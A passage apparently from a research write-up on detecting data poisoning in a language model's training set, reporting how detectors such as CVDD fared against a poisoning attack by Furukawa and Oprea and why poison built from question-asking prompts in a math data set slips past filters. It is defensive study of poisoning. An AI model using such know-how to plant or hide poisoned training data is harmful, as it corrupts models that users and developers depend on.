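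Five of these ten tests found no poison. The best result came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, when it examined only the responses. It caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another detector caught 40% using only the prompts, but 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about the same as flagging at random. Furukawa and Oprea do not describe any sorting, and they did not test activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE.

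The attack relies on prompts that ask for a question on a given topic, paired with responses that supply one. Most responses in a mathematics data set are solutions, which may be why CVDD did best on the responses. Sorting by task would probably put these requests in a small group of their own. A filter that searched inside that group would find little wrong, because the responses fit the prompts. The defender would have to notice the group itself and ask why a collection of solved problems contains requests for new questions.
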